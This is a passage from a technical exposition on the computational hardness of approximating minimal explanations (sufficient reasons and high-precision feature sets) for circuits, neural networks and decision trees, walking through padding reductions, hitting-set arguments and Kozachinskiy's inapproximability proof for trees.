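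Excluding approximations in size takes more padding. The padding grows like (2k)^(1/α), so excluding a factor of d^0.99 (α = 0.01) takes roughly the hundredth power of 2k. This is still polynomial because α stays fixed as the formula grows. If α shrank towards 0 as d grew, the classifier would become too large to write down in polynomial time, so the proof can't exclude a factor like d/log d.

### Returning a set instead of a size

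The theorem concerns algorithms that return a size, but it also applies to practical methods, which return a set of features. Suppose a fast method always returned a set with precision at least δ − γ and at most d^(1−α) times as many features as the smallest δ-relevant set. Counting the features in its result would then solve SAT in the same way, because no set of m or fewer features is precise enough when the formula is unsatisfiable.

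Stating the theorem for sizes makes it stronger, because it shows that even roughly estimating the size of the shortest explanation is hard, even when the method doesn't have to identify any of its features. A user can check by sampling that a returned set of 900 features is precise, but the theorem implies that no fast general test can tell whether five features would have been enough.

The hardness has very little to do with randomness. Some explanation methods set the free features to a fixed baseline value, such as black for image pixels, instead of randomizing them. If the baseline is 0, a free feature is certain to be 0, so a single copy of each variable can replace the block. The rest of the proof works as before, without any probabilities to estimate. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* claims the same hardness for baselines, but its proof, a reduction from maximum clique, has a gap. The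 smallest sufficient set in that reduction consists of all points outside the largest clique. Finding it is the junctions-and-roads problem, which a simple algorithm can solve to within a factor of 2. The claim is still true, because the padding argument proves it.

### Precision can fall when features are added

In the example, the five copies of x1 have precision 0.97. Adding the copies of x2 one at a time changes the precision as follows:

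| Copies of x2 added | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31/32 |
| 1 | 15/16 |
| 2 | 7/8 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2^(−903) |

Each added copy doubles the probability that x2 becomes 1, which violates the clause (NOT x1 OR NOT x2). After two additions, the set falls below the 0.9 threshold. After five, the formula is always false, and getting back above 0.9 while keeping these ten features requires adding all 903 padding features.

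The proof depends on the fact that fixing more block features can lower the precision. If it never could, fixing all of them would be at least as good as fixing any selection, and checking the formula with every variable set to 1 would show whether any selection works. This is the case for formulas without negations. Such a formula is satisfiable only if setting all its variables to 1 satisfies it, so no search is needed. Negations make SAT hard, and in the classifier they appear as features that count against the decision when fixed. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore call this failure of monotonicity essential to their construction.

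It can also lead simple search methods to sets much larger than necessary. One natural method starts with all features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the precision least. In the example, it first drops the 15 block features, because the precision stays at 1 as long as all the padding is fixed. Dropping any of the remaining 903 padding features would lower the precision to about 0.52, so the method stops. Its answer is irreducible at δ = 0.9 but about 180 times as large as the smallest set.

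The opposite method starts with the empty set and adds the most helpful feature at each step. It finds the five copies of x1 in this case, but the theorem implies that it fails badly on some other formulas unless P = NP.

Averaging the precision over all inputs, instead of looking at a single one, restores monotonicity. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature to the set never lowers this average. Suppose we group all inputs that agree on the fixed features, and let s be the share of a group that the classifier labels 1. Two random members of the group receive the same label with probability s² + (1 − s)², and the average precision is the average of this quantity over the groups. Fixing one more feature splits each group in two. If a group with s = 1/2 splits into halves with shares 1/4 and 3/4, the average probability of agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.625. A split can never lower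 this average, because the curve s² + (1 − s)² bends upwards.

The earlier classifier for 8-bit strings with three zeros in a row shows both effects. For the input 01000010, fixing position 2 in addition to position 4 lowers the precision from 0.55 to 0.44, but averaged over all 256 inputs, the same step raises it from 0.547 to 0.569. For many of the inputs with a 0 at position 2, the extra feature supports the decision.

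If precision is monotone and no single feature can be dropped from a set, then no group of features can be dropped either. Bassan and colleagues use this to show that dropping features one at a time always ends in an irreducible set when precision is averaged over inputs, but not always when it is measured for a single input. But an average describes the classifier as a whole, and someone who wants to know why a particular loan application failed needs a set for that application.

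### The theorem as a choice between two extremes

Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, restates the result for circuits without mentioning approximation algorithms. For every ε above 0, it is NP-hard to tell apart the following two cases:

- some set of at most d^ε features has precision at least 1 − ε
- no set of fewer than d − d^ε features has precision at least ε

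In the first case, some tiny set has nearly perfect precision, while in the second, every set that is even mildly precise contains almost all the features. For example, with a million features and ε = 1/4, some set of at most 31 features has a precision of at least 0.75 in the first case. In the second, even a precision of 0.25 requires at least 999,969 features.

The construction produces this contrast if the padding is long enough. In the satisfiable case, a precise set needs at most k features, all from the blocks. In the unsatisfiable case, a set with precision ε can leave out only the k block features and fewer than p padding features. Since k and p don't depend on the padding's length, both become negligible relative to d as the padding grows. The 918-feature example already comes close to this contrast, with five features in the satisfiable case and at least 902 in the unsatisfiable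 case.

This version implies the theorem on approximation factors. If a fast algorithm had factor d^(1/2), then with ε = 1/4 it would return at most d^(1/4) · d^(1/2) = d^(3/4) features in the first case, or about 31,600 out of a million, and at least 999,969 in the second. The same argument works for other factors and thresholds, provided that ε is smaller than α and no larger than 1 − δ or δ − γ.

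Kozachinskiy also splits the proof into two steps. The first step is to determine whether fixing some features at 1, no matter how many, can make a circuit return 1 with probability close to 1, or whether every choice leaves that probability close to 0. The blocks make this problem NP-hard for circuits, because an unsatisfiable formula gives probability 0 for every choice.

The second step adds the padding and turns the question about probability into one about size. If a good choice exists, it uses only features of the original circuit, which are a tiny fraction of the total. If none exists, nearly all of the padding has to be fixed. This step works for any type of classifier that can be joined by OR to a long AND without growing too much, so extending the hardness result to a simpler type only requires a new proof of the first step.

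## What changes when the precision must be perfect?

A feature set with precision 0.99 still lets the decision change in one completion out of a hundred. Where that is too risky, a user needs a sufficient reason, which guarantees the decision for every completion. Requiring this guarantee removes two difficulties that the earlier proofs relied on. First, checking a set no longer requires counting completions, because a single completion with a different decision is enough to reject it. Second, adding features to a sufficient reason always gives another sufficient reason, so an unnecessary feature makes the set larger without lowering its precision.

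Requiring perfect precision makes the search harder for circuits and neural networks. For decision trees it helps, because a simple method then finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

### Sufficient reasons as hitting sets

Let x be the input to explain. Each input y that gets a different decision gives a list of the features on which x and y differ. The input y is a completion of a feature set exactly when the set contains none of the features on that list. A feature set is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from every list. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting-set problem. The junctions-and-roads problem from the previous section is the special case in which every list has two entries.

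Suppose the earlier "feature 1 or all the others" classifier has four features and the input to explain is 1111. The classifier returns 0 on the seven inputs where feature 1 and at least one other feature are off. Each of these inputs gives a list of the features that are off. The shortest lists are {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}, and each of the other four contains one of these. Feature 1 hits every list, and so do features 2, 3 and 4 together.

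Hitting set is NP-hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate when the lists are given. But a circuit with 100 features can have nearly 2^100 lists, and finding even one means finding an input on which the decision changes, which is a SAT problem. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes a method that finds the lists as it needs them. In each round, the method computes a smallest hitting set for the lists found so far and uses a solver to check whether any completion of that set changes the decision. If one does, it provides a new list for the next round. Otherwise, the set is a smallest sufficient reason. The number of rounds is not guaranteed to be polynomial.

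### What a SAT solver can and cannot do

When precision must be perfect, even checking a single feature set is hard. Blanc and colleagues, in their paper on NP oracles, credit Valiant with observing that this check is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short proofs, and here the proof of a "no" is a completion that changes the decision. Sampling does not help, because a set may fail on only one of 2^90 completions.

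Without a solver, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer whose size is bounded by a fixed function of the smallest size, or even of the worst input's certificate complexity, unless P = NP. To prove this, Blanc and colleagues take a formula with n variables and replace each variable by the parity of n new features, which gives d = n² features. If the formula has the same value for every assignment, the empty set is a sufficient reason. Otherwise, a sufficient reason must fix the value of at least one variable, which takes all n features in its block. The smallest size is therefore either 0 for every input or at least √d for every input. An algorithm with either guarantee could tell these cases apart and so solve SAT, since evaluating the formula once shows whether a constant formula is always true or always false.

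A SAT solver removes this obstacle, so it matters what remains hard when every call to the solver takes a single step. With a precision gap, nothing does. One can draw N random inputs in advance and, for any feature set S, turn them into completions by resetting the features in S to their values in x. The solver then looks for a set of at most k features whose observed share of repeated decisions is at least δ − γ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a set with precision below δ − γ passes with probability at most exp(−Nγ²/2). There are 2^d sets, so

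N = 2(d ln 2 + ln(1/η))/γ²

samples keep the probability that any such set passes below η. For 100 features, γ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this is about 15,200 samples. The formula for the solver contains 15,200 copies of the classifier, which is large but polynomial.

Sampling also works for δ = 1 if the algorithm may return a set with precision 0.9. It fails only if the returned set must have precision 1, because then no sample of polynomial size is enough. The remaining option is to check every completion exactly, which places the search in NP^NP.

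The difficulty of checking whether a feature set is a sufficient reason can vary even within one type of classifier. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the majority label of the k training examples closest to it. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) analyses these classifiers for binary features. With one neighbour, checking a set takes polynomial time and finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. With three or more neighbours, the check is coNP-complete and the search is NP^NP-complete.

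### From shortest implicants to neural networks

The first results on approximation at this level came from logic. Umans showed in 1999 that several minimization problems for formulas are NP^NP-hard even to approximate. One of them, the shortest implicant core problem, is close to the search for a sufficient reason. The input is a formula in disjunctive normal form (an OR of terms, each an AND of variables or their negations) and an implicant of that formula. The task is to find the smallest part of the implicant that still makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take.

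For example, take the formula

(NOT c) OR (a AND b)

and the implicant that sets a and b to 1. Neither variable is enough alone, because c may be 1, so the shortest core has size 2. A sufficient reason has more freedom. If the input to explain is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, fixing c alone guarantees that the formula is true. A reduction from one problem to the other has to make c useless.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur do this in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* with a construction that Barceló and colleagues had used for the exact problem. They replace each variable outside the implicant by several copies and join one version of the formula per copy by AND. With three copies, the example becomes

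(NOT c1 OR (a AND b)) AND (NOT c2 OR (a AND b)) AND (NOT c3 OR (a AND b)).

A set of two features that includes a copy of c always leaves another copy free, and the version with that copy can still fail. So a and b together are the only sufficient reason with two features, as in the original problem.

The copies have a cost. If the formula has n variables, the classifier may have up to about n² features, so a factor of n^(1−ε) for the formula becomes roughly the square root of that for the classifier. The theorem accordingly states that for ReLU networks with d features, approximating the smallest sufficient reason within a factor of d^(1/2−ε) is NP^NP-hard for every ε > 0. With 10,000 features, this factor approaches 100 as ε shrinks. (The published proof uses k + 1 copies for a target size k, which guards only against sets of at most k features. Using one copy more than the implicant has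 variables closes this gap and leaves the theorem's factor unchanged.)

The theorem also covers networks with real-valued inputs, where a completion could set a feature to 0.3. A few ReLU units can compute | |z − 1/2| − 1/2 |, which is 0 if z is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. Bassan, Eliav and Gur add such units so that the network keeps its original decision whenever some feature is not binary. Only binary completions can then change the decision, so the problem is the same as with binary inputs.

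The two papers that build on Umans's work credit his 1999 paper with different factors. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* cites it for a factor of n^(1−ε) for shortest implicant cores. Blanc and colleagues cite it for only n^(1/5−ε) for a related problem, and attribute the improvement to n^(1−ε) to a 2001 paper by Ta-Shma, Umans and Zuckerman. If the smaller exponent also applied to implicant cores, the factor for neural networks would be smaller too. This question is unimportant, because the result of Blanc and colleagues gives a larger factor by a different method.

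### The largest possible factor for circuits

Blanc and colleagues proved that for every ε > 0, it is NP^NP-hard to tell apart the following two cases for a circuit with d features, an input and a number k:

- some sufficient reason has at most k features
- every sufficient reason has more than k · d^(1−ε) features

The factor d^(1−ε) is essentially optimal, since a factor of d is trivial to achieve. Wäldchen and colleagues rule out the same factor for precision below 1, but their problem becomes manageable with a SAT solver if γ is above 0. The perfect-precision problem stays intractable even with a SAT solver, unless polynomial-time algorithms with an NP oracle can solve every problem in NP^NP.

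ReLU networks can reproduce any circuit without extra input features, so the factor d^(1−ε) holds for them as well. The square root in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* therefore comes from the paper's reduction, not from the networks.

The proof starts from the problem for which Ta-Shma, Umans and Zuckerman established the factor n^(1−ε). Its input is a circuit C(x, y) with two groups of n binary variables. The circuit accepts x if C(x, y) = 1 for every y. The problem guarantees that C accepts at least one x and that changing 0s to 1s in an accepted x always gives another accepted x. The goal is to find the smallest number of 1s in any accepted x, and it is NP^NP-hard to tell whether this number is at most k or more than k · n^(1−ε).

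This already resembles the search for a sufficient reason, with C as the classifier and the input to be explained having all variables in both groups set to 1. If C accepts an x with only k 1s, those k features are a sufficient reason. Any completion keeps them at 1 and may set others to 1, so C accepts its x-part and outputs 1 for every y.

The other direction fails. Suppose every accepted x has many 1s. A sufficient reason could still be small by fixing features in y, since it then no longer has to work for every y. Blanc and colleagues prevent this by hiding y behind another function. The new classifier is

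f(x, z) = C(x, D(z)),

where D computes the n values of y from a longer string z. D must have the property that fixing a moderate number of features in z still leaves every possible y reachable. Such a function is a zero-error bit-fixing disperser.

The simplest example uses parity, as in the earlier proof about weak guarantees. Let y1 be the parity of z1 and z2, and y2 the parity of z3 and z4. Fixing a single feature of z determines neither y1 nor y2. Three features are enough if y1 and y2 share one. Let y1 be the parity of z1 and z2, and y2 the parity of z2 and z3. Fixing any one feature still leaves all four values of y possible.

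The saving matters because every feature in z counts towards d. In the proof, D has to withstand k · n^(1−ε) fixed features. With separate parity blocks, each variable in y needs a block with one more feature than that. If n = 1,000,000, k = 10 and ε = 1/2, each block has 10,001 features and z has about ten billion. The gap between "at most 10" and "more than 10,000" stays the same, but it is much smaller relative to d. Blanc and colleagues calculate that parity blocks reduce the excluded factor to d^(1/2−ε), the same loss as in the copying construction for neural networks.

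A disperser by Gabizon and Shaltiel (2012) needs only a constant multiple of n features. Blanc and colleagues use 3n, which would be three million here. For large n, fixing almost 2n of these features still leaves every y reachable. The classifier has 4n features in total, so the factor shrinks very little.

Now suppose that every accepted x has more than k · n^(1−ε) 1s. Then every sufficient reason must fix more than k · n^(1−ε) features. If it fixes almost 2n or more features of z, it is larger than n, and so larger than k · n^(1−ε). If it fixes fewer, every y remains reachable, so the features it fixes in x must guarantee the decision for all y by themselves. Setting those features to 1 and the rest of x to 0 gives an accepted x, so there are more than k · n^(1−ε) of those features.

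The theorem is about the smallest sufficient reason for one given input. If the benchmark is instead the certificate complexity of the worst input, the same paper gives an efficient randomized algorithm that uses an NP oracle.

### Decision trees write out their lists

A decision tree avoids all this because its counterexamples can be read from its leaves. Every input that the tree classifies differently from x ends at a leaf with the opposite label. For each such leaf, we can list the features on its path whose required values disagree with x. Every input that reaches the leaf differs from x on all the listed features, and one such input differs on nothing else. A feature set therefore rules out the leaf exactly when it contains at least one listed feature. There is one list per opposite leaf, so there are fewer lists than symbols in the tree's written description.

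*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses these lists to find an irreducible sufficient reason in polynomial time. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves the equivalence in both directions, so any collection of lists also comes from some decision tree and input. One such tree returns the opposite decision on only one input per list, the input that differs from x on exactly the listed features. With m lists, this tree needs at most m · d tests.

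As an example, let the input be 1111 and let the tree work as follows:

- Test feature 1. If it is 0, test feature 2, where 0 leads to an opposite leaf.
- If feature 1 is 1, test feature 3.
- If feature 3 is 0, test feature 2, where 0 leads to an opposite leaf. If feature 2 is 1, test feature 4, where 0 leads to an opposite leaf.
- All other leaves agree with the decision for 1111.

The path to the first opposite leaf requires features 1 and 2 to be 0, which gives the list {1,2}. The second path requires feature 1 to be 1, as it is in the input, and features 2 and 3 to be 0, which gives {2,3}. The third gives {3,4}. No single feature is in all three lists, since {1,2} and {3,4} share no feature, but every list contains feature 2 or feature 3.

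| Features fixed | Hits {1,2} | Hits {2,3} | Hits {3,4} | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no | 9/16 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 7/8 |
| 1 and 4 | yes | no | yes | 3/4 |
| 2 and 3 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The precision is 1 exactly when the set hits every list. If a lower precision is acceptable, the set may miss some lists, so this equivalence no longer describes the problem.

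### A logarithmic factor for trees

The greedy method for hitting set repeatedly picks the feature that appears in the most lists not yet hit, until every list is hit. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2022), which applies the method to a different problem, cites Johnson (1974) and Chvátal (1979) for the proof that the resulting set's size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible.

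The argument is short. Suppose there are L lists and the smallest hitting set has k features. These k features hit all the remaining lists between them, so at every step some feature hits at least 1/k of those lists. Each step thus leaves at most a share 1 − 1/k of them. After k ln L steps, rounded up, fewer than one list remains, which means none. The method therefore returns at most k ln L + 1 features, and its approximation factor is at most

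1 + ln L.

Together with the equivalence for trees, this gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a sufficient reason at most 1 + ln L times as large as the smallest, where L is the number of opposite leaves. This factor does not depend on the number of input features. In the example with three opposite leaves, the bound is three features and the greedy method finds two. The factor is 7.9 for a thousand opposite leaves and 14.8 for a million.

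The same approach fails for circuits. There can be one list for each of up to 2^d inputs, so the bound of 1 + ln L can reach about 1 + 0.69d, which is hardly better than the trivial factor. The greedy method would also have to count exponentially many lists at each step.

For trees, there is little room to improve on the ln L factor. Any collection of lists corresponds to a tree, so a better factor for trees would give a better factor for hitting set in general. Hitting set is equivalent to set cover, and a standard result on set cover implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of c ln L for any constant c < 1 unless P = NP.

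An irreducible set has no such guarantee. The "feature 1 or all the others" classifier has a small decision tree, which tests feature 1 and then, if it is off, tests the others in turn. For the all-ones input, the greedy method picks feature 1, which is in every list, and stops. A method that starts with all features and happens to drop feature 1 first ends with the other d − 1 features.

Such bad cases seem to be rare in trees learned from data. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, trained trees on 90 datasets and explained up to 100 inputs per tree. For each input, they took the features on its path through the tree and dropped redundant ones until no more could be removed. They also computed a smallest sufficient reason by using a solver for MaxSAT, an optimization version of SAT, to find a smallest set that contains at least one feature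 from every list.

Audemard and colleagues report detailed results for 12 of the datasets. The median size was the same for both methods in all but one, a dataset on criminal recidivism, where the medians were 14 and 13. That dataset had the largest trees of the 12, averaging about 13,800 nodes. Even where the medians were equal, the sets may have differed in size for some inputs, but the researchers also observe that the simple method often finds a smallest set.

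A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, even counting only the smallest ones. For one image of a handwritten digit, Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 irreducible sufficient reasons, and two of the ones they show differ in many pixels. A user who receives one of the smallest sufficient reasons therefore learns that its features guarantee the decision, but not that other features are irrelevant to it.

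## Does the hardness remain for decision trees?

Decision trees are the most promising candidate for an exception. When perfect precision is required, they allow a logarithmic approximation factor, while circuits allow almost nothing better than the trivial one. A feature set's precision is also easy to compute exactly for a decision tree, which removes the counting half of the original difficulty. Satisfiability is easy too. If no path tests the same feature twice, the tree returns 1 for some input exactly when it has a leaf labelled 1, which one pass through the tree can check.

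Arenas and colleagues proved that finding a smallest δ-relevant set is hard for trees, but left open how well an algorithm could approximate it. A year later, in 2023, Kozachinskiy proved that for any ε above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish two cases unless SAT can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. In the first case, some set of at most d^ε features has precision at least 1 − ε. In the second, every set with precision at least ε has at least d − d^ε features. These are the same two cases as for circuits, so the theorem rules out the same approximation factors, d^(1−α), with the same tolerance for low precision. This assumption about SAT is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Quasi-polynomial time means 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n, such as n^(log n), whose exponent grows very slowly. Few researchers expect SAT to have an algorithm that fast.

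### Why the circuit proof fails for trees

The proof for circuits replaces each variable of a formula with a block of features. The block is 1 if its features are fixed and almost always 0 if they are free. Reusing this proof would require writing the formula as a decision tree. No polynomial-time method can do that for every formula unless P = NP, because SAT could then be solved by looking for a leaf labelled 1.

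Starting from a tree instead of a formula does not make the block construction produce hard instances. If every test in the tree examined a whole block, one could pick any leaf labelled 1, fix the blocks that have to be 1 on the way to it, and leave the others free. The free blocks would almost always evaluate to 0, so the input would almost always reach that leaf. Hard trees therefore need free features that behave like real coin flips instead of almost always acting as 0.

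Kozachinskiy's intermediate problem, the first of the two steps described earlier, has this property. For a tree, the problem is to tell whether fixing some features at 1 can make the tree return 1 with probability at least 1 − κ, or whether every such choice leaves that probability below κ, for a small constant κ. If we could also fix features at 0, we could fix the features along the path to any leaf labelled 1 and get probability 1. When we can fix features only at 1, many leaves usually remain reachable, and fixing a feature can help in one branch but hurt in another.

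As in the circuit proof, padding turns the difference in probability into a difference in size. Every feature of the input to explain equals 1. The proof replaces each leaf labelled 0 with a chain of tests that returns 1 only if all padding features are 1. With M padding features, each chain has M + 1 leaves, so the tree stays polynomial in size.

For a core tree with N features, Kozachinskiy uses (N + log₂(2/ε))^(1/ε) padding features, rounded up. With N = 10 and ε = 1/4, that is 13⁴ = 28,561. If some choice of core features gives probability at least 7/8, then at most 10 features are enough for a precision of 7/8. If every choice stays below 1/8, the padding has to contribute more than 1/8 to reach even a precision of 1/4, so at most two padding features can be free. The set then contains at least 28,559 of the 28,571 features.

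### A source problem with a gap

The remaining step is to show that the intermediate problem is hard. Kozachinskiy starts from a variant of SAT called 1-in-k exact hitting set. Its input is a list of clauses, each containing exactly k variables and no negations. An assignment satisfies a clause if it sets exactly one of the k variables to 1.

Setting variables 1 and 6 to 1 and the others to 0 satisfies all four of the clauses {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4,6} and {3,5,6}, because each contains exactly one of those two variables. No assignment satisfies all of {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. If only one variable is 1, the clause without it has none, and if two or more are 1, at least two clauses contain more than one of them. An assignment can therefore satisfy at most three of these four clauses.

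Random assignments do fairly well on such problems. If each variable is 1 with probability 1/k, a given clause has exactly one 1 with probability (1 − 1/k)^(k−1). This is 0.387 for k = 10 and falls towards 1/e, about 0.368, as k grows. Guruswami and Trevisan proved in 2005 that for any share of clauses above 1/e, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with all clauses satisfiable from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than that share. Kozachinskiy needs this result only for a share of 1/2 and fixes a suitable k.

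The constant k matters because a tree needs at most 2^k leaves to check the k features in one clause, however long the whole formula is.

### Checking one clause

Each variable of the formula becomes a feature of the tree. Leaving the feature free stands for setting the variable to 1, and fixing it at 1 stands for setting the variable to 0. A clause is then satisfied when exactly one of its features is free. The circuit proof uses the opposite convention for free and fixed features.

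The tree for a clause tests its k features and one additional feature, z. It returns 1 in two situations:

- exactly one of the clause's features is 0
- all of the clause's features are 1 and z is 0

If z and exactly one clause feature are free, that clause feature is 0 half the time, in which case the tree returns 1. Otherwise the result depends on z, which is 0 half the time. The tree therefore returns 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

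If t clause features are free, exactly one of them is 0 with probability t/2^t. All of them are 1 with probability 1/2^t, and if z is free, half of these cases also count. This gives the following probabilities:

| Clause features left free | Probability of 1 with z free | Probability of 1 with z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7/16 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 9/32 | 1/4 |

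Kozachinskiy calls a choice good if it leaves z and exactly one clause feature free, and bad otherwise. A good choice gives 3/4, and a bad one gives at most 5/8. Without z there would be no gap, because one or two free clause features would both give 1/2, as the last column shows. The extra cases from z add 1/4 with one free clause feature but only 1/8 with two.

Fixing features raises the probability until only one is free, and fixing that last feature lowers it. This pattern depends on an "exactly one" condition, which no monotone classifier can implement.

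### Choosing a clause at random

The next step combines the clause trees into one tree that checks a random clause. The obvious method, selecting the clause with a few new features, has a flaw because fixing those features can make the tree always check the same clause. With four clauses, for example, two features are enough, with 00 for the first clause and 11 for the last. Fixing both at 1 always selects the last clause, and satisfying that clause alone would give a probability of 3/4, as much as satisfying all four.

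Kozachinskiy's solution is to penalize fixing these selector features. For m clauses there are 2l + 1 selectors, where l is the smallest whole number with m ≤ 2^(2l). If most selectors are 0, the tree returns 1 immediately. If most are 1, their exact pattern determines which clause the tree checks. Exactly half of all patterns have a majority of 1s, so there are 2^(2l) such patterns, enough to give every clause at least one. Since selectors can only be fixed at 1, fixing any of them makes the tree less likely to return 1 immediately.

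If the formula is satisfiable and the selectors are free, the tree returns 1 immediately half the time and otherwise returns 1 with probability 3/4. The total probability of returning 1 is 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8.

The first formula above has four clauses, so l = 1 and there are three selectors. The patterns 110, 101, 011 and 111 each stand for one clause. Different choices give:

| Features fixed at 1 | Probability of output 1 |
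|---|---|
| none | 0.72 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.875 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and one selector | 0.81 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and all selectors | 0.75 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and z | 0.75 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.75 |

Fixing features 2 to 5 leaves features 1 and 6 free, which matches the satisfying assignment. Fixing features 2 and 3 satisfies only the first clause. For the second formula, the best choices satisfy two or three of the four clauses and reach 27/32, about 0.84.

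To prove a gap in general, suppose that no assignment satisfies more than half of the clauses. If all selectors are free, at least m/2 clauses are bad, and each has at least one pattern. There are fewer than 4m patterns with a majority of 1s, so more than 1/8 of them belong to bad clauses. Each bad clause returns 1 with probability at most 5/8 instead of 3/4, a loss of at least 1/8. The tree checks a clause half the time, so the overall probability is below 7/8 by more than 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/128.

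If someone fixes at least one selector, the proof grants that every clause the tree can still reach is satisfied. Even then, the probability is at most 1 minus a quarter of the chance that most selectors are 1. With one selector fixed, that chance is

1/2 + C(2l, l)/2^(2l+1),

where C(2l, l) is the number of ways to choose l things out of 2l. The excess over 1/2 shrinks as the number of selectors grows, because one vote matters less in a larger electorate:

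| Clauses | Selectors | Chance of a majority of 1s with one selector fixed | Loss compared with 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.623 | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 0.588 | 0.022 |
| 10^12 | 41 | 0.563 | 0.016 |

The loss is proportional to 1/√l for large l, and l is proportional to log m. If the formula is satisfiable, some choice makes the tree return 1 with probability 7/8. If no assignment satisfies more than half of the clauses, every choice gives a probability of at most 7/8 − c/√(ln m), where c is a positive constant.

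### Amplification and the size of the tree

A margin of c/√(ln m) is much too small for the theorem, which requires probabilities close to 0 and 1. Kozachinskiy widens it by building the earlier sampling test into the classifier. The final tree runs K copies of the tree just described, each with its own features, and returns 1 if at least a 7/8 − g/2 share of them do, where g is the margin. This threshold is halfway between the probabilities in the two cases.

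By Hoeffding's inequality, K = 2 ln(2/κ)/g² copies are enough to bring the probability above 1 − κ in the satisfiable case and below κ in the other. Choosing different feature sets in different copies doesn't help, because no choice raises any single copy's probability above 7/8 − g. Since g² is proportional to 1/ln m, the number of copies is proportional to log m.

Each copy is a tree of depth O(log m), meaning at most a constant times log m. It tests the 2l + 1 selectors, the k features of one clause and z. Running K = O(log m) copies one after another gives depth O(log² m). A binary tree of depth d can have up to 2^d leaves, so the final tree may have as many as 2^(O(log² m)) = m^(O(log m)) leaves. This quasi-polynomial size is the only reason for the stronger assumption. A polynomial-time algorithm for the gap problem, applied to a tree of this size, would solve SAT in time quasi-polynomial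 in the length of the formula.

The number of features stays polynomial, but the number of leaves multiplies with each run. Branches of a tree cannot merge, so the tree needs a separate branch for every possible history of earlier runs, even though only the number of successes matters. Free binary decision diagrams allow merging, so histories with the same number of successes can share a branch. After each run there are at most K + 1 possible counts, so about K² copies of the small tree are enough, and the diagram is polynomial in size. The precision of these diagrams is also easy to compute, so the same proof works for them under P ≠ NP alone.

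The construction is useful only for describing growth. For a formula with 1,000 clauses and κ = 1/8, the margin is about 0.0305, which requires nearly 6,000 copies. The resulting tree is more than 70,000 tests deep and too large for any computer to store.

### What follows from P ≠ NP alone

Part of the result holds without the repetition or the stronger assumption. Kozachinskiy doesn't state this part separately, but it follows from the same construction. For this part, we leave out the copies and add the padding directly to the small tree, which takes only polynomial time to build. If the formula is satisfiable, fixing some of the n features that stand for its variables gives precision 7/8. Otherwise the core falls short of 7/8 by at least g, and the padding has to make up the difference. If f padding features are free, the padding contributes at most 2^(−f), so f can be at most log₂(1/g)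 and the remaining padding features must be fixed.

If the padding has 1,000 features, four features are enough for precision 7/8 with the first small formula, but the smallest 7/8-relevant set with the second has 1,000 features. One such set fixes two of the formula's features and 998 of the padding features, which gives a precision of about 0.88.

So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the size of the smallest 7/8-relevant set of a decision tree within a factor of d^(1−α), provided the precision must reach the full 7/8. The amplified theorem also covers algorithms that may accept a lower precision, but it needs a stronger assumption. Without the repeated copies, an algorithm that may accept a precision of 0.84 needs none of the padding for either formula, so the two formulas can no longer be distinguished by the sizes of their sets. Someone who wants an explanation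 would hardly notice the difference between 0.84 and 0.875, so the amplified theorem is more relevant.

Nobody seems to have published a proof of the full theorem under P ≠ NP alone. Kozachinskiy joined Arenas and colleagues for the 2025 journal version of their paper. In the abstract, they report "sharp non-approximability results under a widely believed complexity hypothesis" but don't name the hypothesis. Subercaseaux and colleagues still cite Kozachinskiy's 2023 note for trees. In 2026, Bassan and colleagues proved that some explanation problems for single inputs allow no bounded approximation factor, but they proved this for neural networks and tree ensembles, not for single trees.

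The stronger assumption may well be a by-product of this proof. If the margin g stayed constant as the formula grew, a constant number of copies would be enough, and the tree would have polynomial size. The margin shrinks only when a selector is fixed, and the proof's bound for that case is generous because it counts every clause that can still be satisfied as satisfied. A different selector or a closer analysis might give a better margin.

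### Why perfect precision is so much easier

At precision 1, the greedy algorithm for trees has an approximation factor of 1 + ln L, where L is the number of opposite leaves. At any fixed precision below 1, even 0.999, Kozachinskiy's theorem rules out every factor of the form d^(1−α). Accepting a few wrong completions therefore makes the problem harder to approximate, even though it gives an algorithm more sets to choose from.

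The two padded trees show what changes. Their smallest sets have the following sizes:

| Formula | Precision at least 7/8 | Precision exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | 4 | 1,000 |
| not satisfiable | 1,000 | 1,000 |

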